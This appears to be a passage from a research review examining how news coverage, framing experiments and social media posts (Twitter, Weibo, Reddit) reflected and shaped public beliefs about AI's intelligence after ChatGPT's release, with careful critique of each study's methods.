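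Recruiting people before they start using chatbots gets harder every year. Those who still avoid chatbots are often wary of them, and using one may affect them differently than it affected the enthusiasts who signed up in 2022. Only a study that was already running could have recorded how intelligent those enthusiasts thought AI was before they tried a chatbot. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) describes a study that started early enough, with yearly surveys and interviews of Chinese painters from 2021 to 2025. The painters reported how often they used generative AI and whether they saw it as a helpful tool, but the survey did not cover how intelligent they thought AI was.

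## News coverage, messages about AI and reactions to new models

Most people heard about ChatGPT before they used it. By the end of 2022, more than four in five American adults had heard or read something about AI, but in 2023 only 18% had tried ChatGPT. If those who hadn't tried it changed their minds about AI's intelligence in those first months, the cause must have been news, social media or conversation.

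### How much coverage grew

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, using 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The average number of articles mentioning AI rose from 132 a month to 842. The researchers call this a tenfold increase in their summary, but it is a little over sixfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so even sixfold may be too high.

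Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, counted headlines about AI in ten newspapers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany over the twelve months to May 2023. They found 273 before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 after it, about five times as many. Coverage was still growing when their data ended, having risen from 44 headlines in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023.

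The increase in AI coverage after ChatGPT's release varied a great deal between outlets. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected were published before the release. The *Manchester Evening News* ran 27 times as many AI headlines afterwards, while *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish regional paper that already covered the subject, ran about twice as many.

Neither study has a baseline free of news about impressive AI. The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all reached the public in 2022, so newspapers were already covering such AI before ChatGPT appeared.

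### Danger and "AI anxiety"

Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the type of situation a sentence describes, known as its semantic frame. "Artists warn against AI images", for example, contains a warning frame. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that rise was to be expected, because articles also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), which gave each one more chances to contain such a frame. The share of all frames that concerned danger, which adjusts for this, rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

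The role of AI in these sentences changed more. Two researchers read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. Many of the later sentences were about fraud and cheating, and others referred to unspecified "AI risks".

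Sanguinetti and Palomo scored headlines from 0 to 10 for what they call AI anxiety, the unease that comes from portraying AI as a kind of alien that acts on its own and that nobody understands. They thought that sorting headlines into positive and negative didn't capture this. They based the score on nine features, including whether AI was the one acting in the sentence, whether its verb described a human action, whether the headline referred to a threat such as an AI uprising, and how few real people and places it named. They combined the features by principal component analysis, which merges measurements that tend to vary together.

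The average score rose by 10.6% after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 6.8% in the five national newspapers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms rushed to cover a subject they had little experience with.

The 61.4% rise in the regional papers' anxiety score is probably inflated. The text gives separate figures for four of the five papers, and their scores rose by between 16% and 59%. The growth rates also imply that *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, ran about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the release but only a third afterwards. If the group score is an average over headlines, it would have risen even if no paper had changed its style, because papers with higher scores had started to cover AI.

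The index is also a rough measure. Its features were not very consistent with one another, with a reliability score of 0.587 when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Future tense, pronouns and easy words all count towards anxiety, so a harmless headline such as "Will AI plan your next holiday?" could score quite high. No readers took part, so the index describes how newspapers wrote, not how anyone felt.

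Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones after the release, although the positive share fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half. *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, Roe and Perkins's study of 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, found the portrayal of AI complex and at times paradoxical. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 found that journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical of AI than people had assumed.

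More recent studies use larger or more detailed collections of news texts. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026) sorts the risks described in 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers by what they threaten. All the texts date from the year after ChatGPT's release, so the study has no earlier period for comparison. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) labels the moral of each story in 12,924 articles from 12 news sources and finds that North American news leans towards cautionary tales. That may be relevant to the American polls, in which far more people expect AI to harm society than to help it, but the labels don't measure how the stories affect readers.

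### AI as something that thinks and speaks

The verbs used in news coverage can also affect how intelligent people think AI is. Ryazanov and colleagues counted sentences in which AI thinks, believes, notices or speaks. These fell from 3.22% of sentences about AI before ChatGPT's release to 2.33% afterward, so coverage described AI in less human terms on average.

However, the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. Someone who read only articles about AI would have seen human-like language in a smaller share of sentences, but an ordinary newspaper reader would have seen it about five times as often.

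The drop in the share may also have little to do with ChatGPT. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences repeated the cliché of an image generator showing what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 60, and the share fell when that fashion faded. Meanwhile, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common.

Language that treats AI as a person is harder to count than articles. The two researchers who read the sentences agreed on how human-like each one made AI seem only about 60% to 65% of the time. The one trained in computer science tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw AI described as a person. The method also missed chatbots with human names and any use of "he" or "she".

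### Why rising coverage does not explain rising ratings

News coverage of AI grew at least fivefold between 2022 and 2023, and Americans' ratings of AI's mental abilities rose by three points between late 2021 and spring 2023. The coverage may have raised the ratings, but at least three other explanations fit the same pattern.

- ChatGPT could have caused both. Newspapers wrote about it because it was impressive, and people were impressed because they had tried it or watched a friend use it.
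- Interest could have driven the coverage. Google searches for AI surged at the same time as the articles, and editors publish more of what people are looking for.
- People who already thought highly of AI could have read more about it, which would be a selection effect.

The later figures make it less likely that hearing more about AI steadily raised people's opinion of its abilities. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between December 2022 and June 2025, but the average rating of AI's mental abilities was back at its 2021 level by the end of 2024. It is still possible that early coverage raised the ratings and later, more critical coverage lowered them.

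*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, goes further, concluding that longitudinal research confirms the influence of framing and changes in tone on public sentiment. But for the reasons above, matching trends in tone and opinion cannot confirm that tone influenced opinion. The review also describes a 2024 study in which reading news about AI was associated with both more trust and more fear, so an average could hide even a real effect.

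Comparing places whose newspapers covered AI differently might be a better test. If people in Manchester had raised their estimates of AI's intelligence much more than people in Galicia, where local coverage only doubled, that would be some evidence that coverage influenced them. Nobody seems to have collected such data at the time, and the two places differ in many other ways. Researchers can avoid the problem of such differences by running experiments that randomly assign people to receive different messages.

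### Texts with and without human-like language

Critics of human-like language about AI assume that it misleads people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 American Prolific users between January and May 2026. They took published articles about LLMs or recommendation systems (programs that suggest videos or products) and wrote two versions of each. For example, one version said that nobody knows how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages.

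The questions produced 13 measures. Some covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. Others measured whether people expected AI to match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, which is closely related to how intelligent they think it is.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. An ordinary significance test cannot provide evidence of no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small.

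On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two versions. The combined result was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would be as good as human teachers. Among people who read about LLMs, there was weak evidence that the wording affected that answer, but one weak result in 13 could easily be chance.

A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000), and they lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Across six questions about whether AI would replace human workers, the evidence favoured no change in their average answer. The articles therefore lowered people's approval of AI without changing their average estimate of what it could do at work.

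The result for safety testing is less reliable than the result for society. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn more doubtful answers whatever people had read. They asked the same question about society both times. The comparison of wordings does not have this weakness, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

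### Videos that present AI as a companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* that a message could change what people think AI can do. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups of just under 120. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how LLMs learn from data, but differed in one section. In that section, the machine video covered how LLMs generate text, the tool video covered what tasks they suit, and the companion video covered how they can act as social partners with intentions of their own.

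Everyone then rated LLMs from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities. The capacities fell into three groups: cognitive ones such as remembering things, emotional ones such as having intentions, and physical ones such as feeling tired. The table compares people who watched the companion video with everyone else.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
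| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physical capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like LLMs are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised ratings of both intellect and feeling by about half a point. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions as well as repeating what they heard. The video made people somewhat less sure that LLMs lack emotions, but feeling still scored low in every group, and most people were not persuaded that LLMs have emotions.

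The machine and tool videos barely changed ratings of mental capacities compared with no video, but they did change other attitudes. People who watched the tool video trusted LLMs' answers more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), so the video that portrayed AI as having the most mind did not produce the most trust. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings.

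In August 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and found no sign that the effect had changed. But average ratings of cognitive capacities, which included "having intelligence", fell across the four groups to 5.22, from 5.58 for the same items nine months earlier. Ratings of emotional capacities hardly changed. The two samples had to pass different screening questions, which may explain part of the fall, but it matches the decline in other surveys since 2023.

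The second experiment also tested how using an AI affects people who have seen a message about it. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a made-up AI assistant. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. Among participants who had watched the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after this task gave them 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them before it. That difference is almost as large as the video's effect in the first experiment, but it only just reached statistical significance. The tool group showed a similar difference, and the other two groups showed no clear difference.

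The videos had little effect on behaviour. People chose the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they watched. Those who saw the machine video relied on Theta somewhat less when its answer contradicted itself.

### One chatbot, several descriptions

Descriptions of a chatbot can also affect how people experience talking to it. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people talk to the same chatbot after telling them it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who believed it cared about them found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated chatbot than with a simple one.

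Part of this comparison depends on what participants came to believe, not only on what the researchers told them. People inclined to like chatbots may have been more likely both to believe the caring description and to give higher scores. Even so, the result agrees with the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, in which a flattering or unflattering introduction still affected intelligence ratings after three tasks.

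Pataranutaporn and colleagues also saw signs of a feedback loop, in which the user and the chatbot reinforced the user's first impression. LLMs adapt to the way people talk to them, so a person who expects warmth may write warmly, get a warm reply and take it as proof that they were right. A documentary or newspaper article cannot respond this way, so a description read just before a conversation may have more influence than the same words in the news.

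### Why some messages change opinions

The most obvious difference between these experiments is that Hou and colleagues changed only the wording. The companion video and the articles on catastrophic risk contained claims that many people would not have accepted beforehand. The machine and tool videos also contained claims, but "tool" was already one of the most common metaphors for AI, and the videos probably added little to what viewers already believed about its mind. This evidence suggests that a message about AI changes people's view of it only if it contains something new to them.

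The experiments also measured different things, so their results may not conflict. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether LLMs can remember, reason or have intentions. Human-like wording might have raised those ratings without changing anyone's opinion about jobs or safety tests. Researchers could test this by giving new participants the two versions of Hou and colleagues' text and then asking them Chen and colleagues' 40 questions.

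The medium might also matter, since a narrated video may hold attention better than eight pages of text and adds a human voice. No experiment described here presented the same message as both video and text, so the effect of the medium is unknown. Length cannot explain the difference, because the shorter message had the larger effect on beliefs about AI's abilities.

People's existing knowledge may matter more. By 2026, Hou and colleagues' participants had been reading about AI for over three years, so one more article that said "think" instead of "process" was unlikely to surprise them. An article in December 2022 might have had more influence, because many readers had no settled view of chatbots, but nobody can test that now. Prior use should also weaken the influence of messages, and the drop in ratings after the Theta task suggests that experience can undo part of a message's effect.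 But Morabito and colleagues found that descriptions affected frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else, so experience does not seem to make people immune.

Each of these studies tested one message in one session, whereas newspaper readers saw hundreds of headlines, many of them contradictory. An effect too small to detect after a single reading could build up over months or fade within a day. Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both call for studies of repeated exposure. Researchers would have to send messages to one group over weeks and none to another.

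### What early posts about ChatGPT showed

Researchers can use social media posts to study past opinion without having planned a survey at the time. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, analysed about three million English posts about generative AI tools from January 2019 to March 2023. They used a language model to estimate the probability that each post was positive, neutral or negative. Each post's score was its positive probability minus its negative one, so a post rated 70% positive, 20% neutral and 10% negative would score 0.6.

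The number of people posting about AI rose rapidly after ChatGPT's release. Average sentiment towards AI in general also rose in early 2023, but almost all of that rise came from posts about cryptocurrency, whose promoters had begun adding the AI hashtag to their messages. Sentiment in posts on other topics did not change abruptly.

Miyazaki and colleagues also followed individuals, which most social media studies do not. They compared posts about AI by 100 users from each of 30 occupations in the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. People posted about AI more often afterwards, but their sentiment did not change overall. Three occupations became more positive, though with 30 occupations, one or two such results would be expected by chance. One of the three was illustrators, who were otherwise the most hostile because companies had trained image generators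 on their work without permission.

Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Last Week with ChatGPT*, studied 145,219 posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and compared the period before GPT-4's release in March 2023 with the seven weeks after it. Posts became more positive. The positive share of posts about homework rose from 4.7% to 17.9%, and the negative share of posts about exams and cheating fell from 41.9% to 23.7%. Tian and colleagues suggest that a better model improved people's opinion.

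The change could also have come from a shift in who was posting and what they were posting about. Of the 49,358 users in the study, only 5,780 wrote in both periods. Posts containing the word "cheating" fell from 1,569 to 138, while those containing "examination" fell only from 1,921 to 1,325. The exam category may have become less negative mainly because people were discussing cheating much less. Access to ChatGPT was also restricted in China, so many of the posters must have been reacting to reports and videos rather than to their own use of GPT-4.

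### Reactions to new models on Reddit

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examines how opinion changed around many model releases. It uses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025, and compares equal periods before and after each release. The table shows four of the largest shifts, in percentage points.

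| Model | Change in positive share | Change in negative share | What posters discussed more after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Coding and automation |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, Elon Musk's politics |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of the previous model, worse performance |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Outages, censorship, comparisons with rivals |

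When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it demonstrated live voice and video features that most users could not yet try. Posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest shift in any theme. A backlash came when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Some people complained that their writing or coding had suffered, while others felt they had lost a companion. Complaints fell after GPT-5.1, though more because the anger had subsided than because people were enthusiastic. People responded mainly with excitement to Claude 4, which arrived together with the general release of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

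Little of the reaction to new models is about their intelligence. DeepSeek R1 had the most negative reception, partly because demand was so high that people could not get access, but many posts on the same forum admired its technical ability. Posters who missed GPT-4o may have agreed that GPT-5 was more capable and still wanted the old model back. The clearest evidence on perceived capability is the rise in posts from some of OpenAI's most committed users saying that GPT-5 performed worse than its predecessor.

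Opinions of AI in posts moved in different directions depending on the company. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from about 27% to 46% between late 2022 and late 2025, while the negative share for Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025.

### How programs extract opinions from posts

Rahimzadeh and colleagues used LLMs to analyse 668,063 posts in steps. One LLM identified which AI systems each post mentioned, using a list of 189 entries so that "GPT4" and "ChatGPT 4" would count as the same system. In a sample that people had checked, it matched 83% of the mentions exactly. Another LLM labelled posts that mentioned a single system as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of three human readers, scoring 0.82 out of 1 on 150 posts.

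To find out what people were talking about, the team divided the posts into 365 batches and had an LLM suggest themes for each. They merged the resulting 4,979 themes, many of them near-duplicates, into 236. Checking every post against all 236 would have taken too long, so they checked each post only against the themes from its own batch. A post could therefore fit a theme it was never checked against.

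A larger problem is that sentiment is a poor measure of how intelligent people think AI is. One Weibo post complained that ChatGPT was "too intelligent" and would weaken people's thinking. Tian and colleagues rightly give it as an example of a negative post, but its writer clearly thought ChatGPT was very intelligent. A post that cheerfully mocks a chatbot's stupid answer might score as positive. Researchers could train a program to label how capable a post makes AI sound, as Cheng and colleagues did for metaphors, and track that score across model releases.

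### Why posters do not represent the public

People who write about AI online are not a random sample of those who use it, and they represent non-users even less well. Reddit's AI forums attract early adopters and technical users who chose to join a group about a particular product. Some accounts are also automated. Miyazaki and colleagues removed 13,315 accounts that looked automated, which had written about 17% of the posts they first collected. Rahimzadeh and colleagues could not tell which Reddit posts AI had written.

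Even among real users, posts over-represent strong feelings. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are satisfied with a new model and 100 are annoyed. If 2% of the satisfied users and 20% of the annoyed ones each write a post about it, 18 posts will be positive and 20 negative. More than half of the posts will be negative even though 90% of users are satisfied. In the Reddit data as a whole, 38% of posts were negative and 20% were positive, which could mean that disappointment was widespread or only that disappointed people write more.

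A constant bias of this kind would matter less for changes over time, but a release also changes who posts. In the period before DeepSeek released R1, 119 posts mentioned one of the company's models and no other, compared with 2,253 in the period after. The same count for Grok models rose from 331 to 1,839 around the release of Grok 3. Most of the later posts must have come from people who had not posted in the earlier period, so the shift in sentiment compares two different groups of people. Following only those who posted both before and after, as Miyazaki and colleagues did on Twitter, would remove that problem but would still leave out everyone who never posts.
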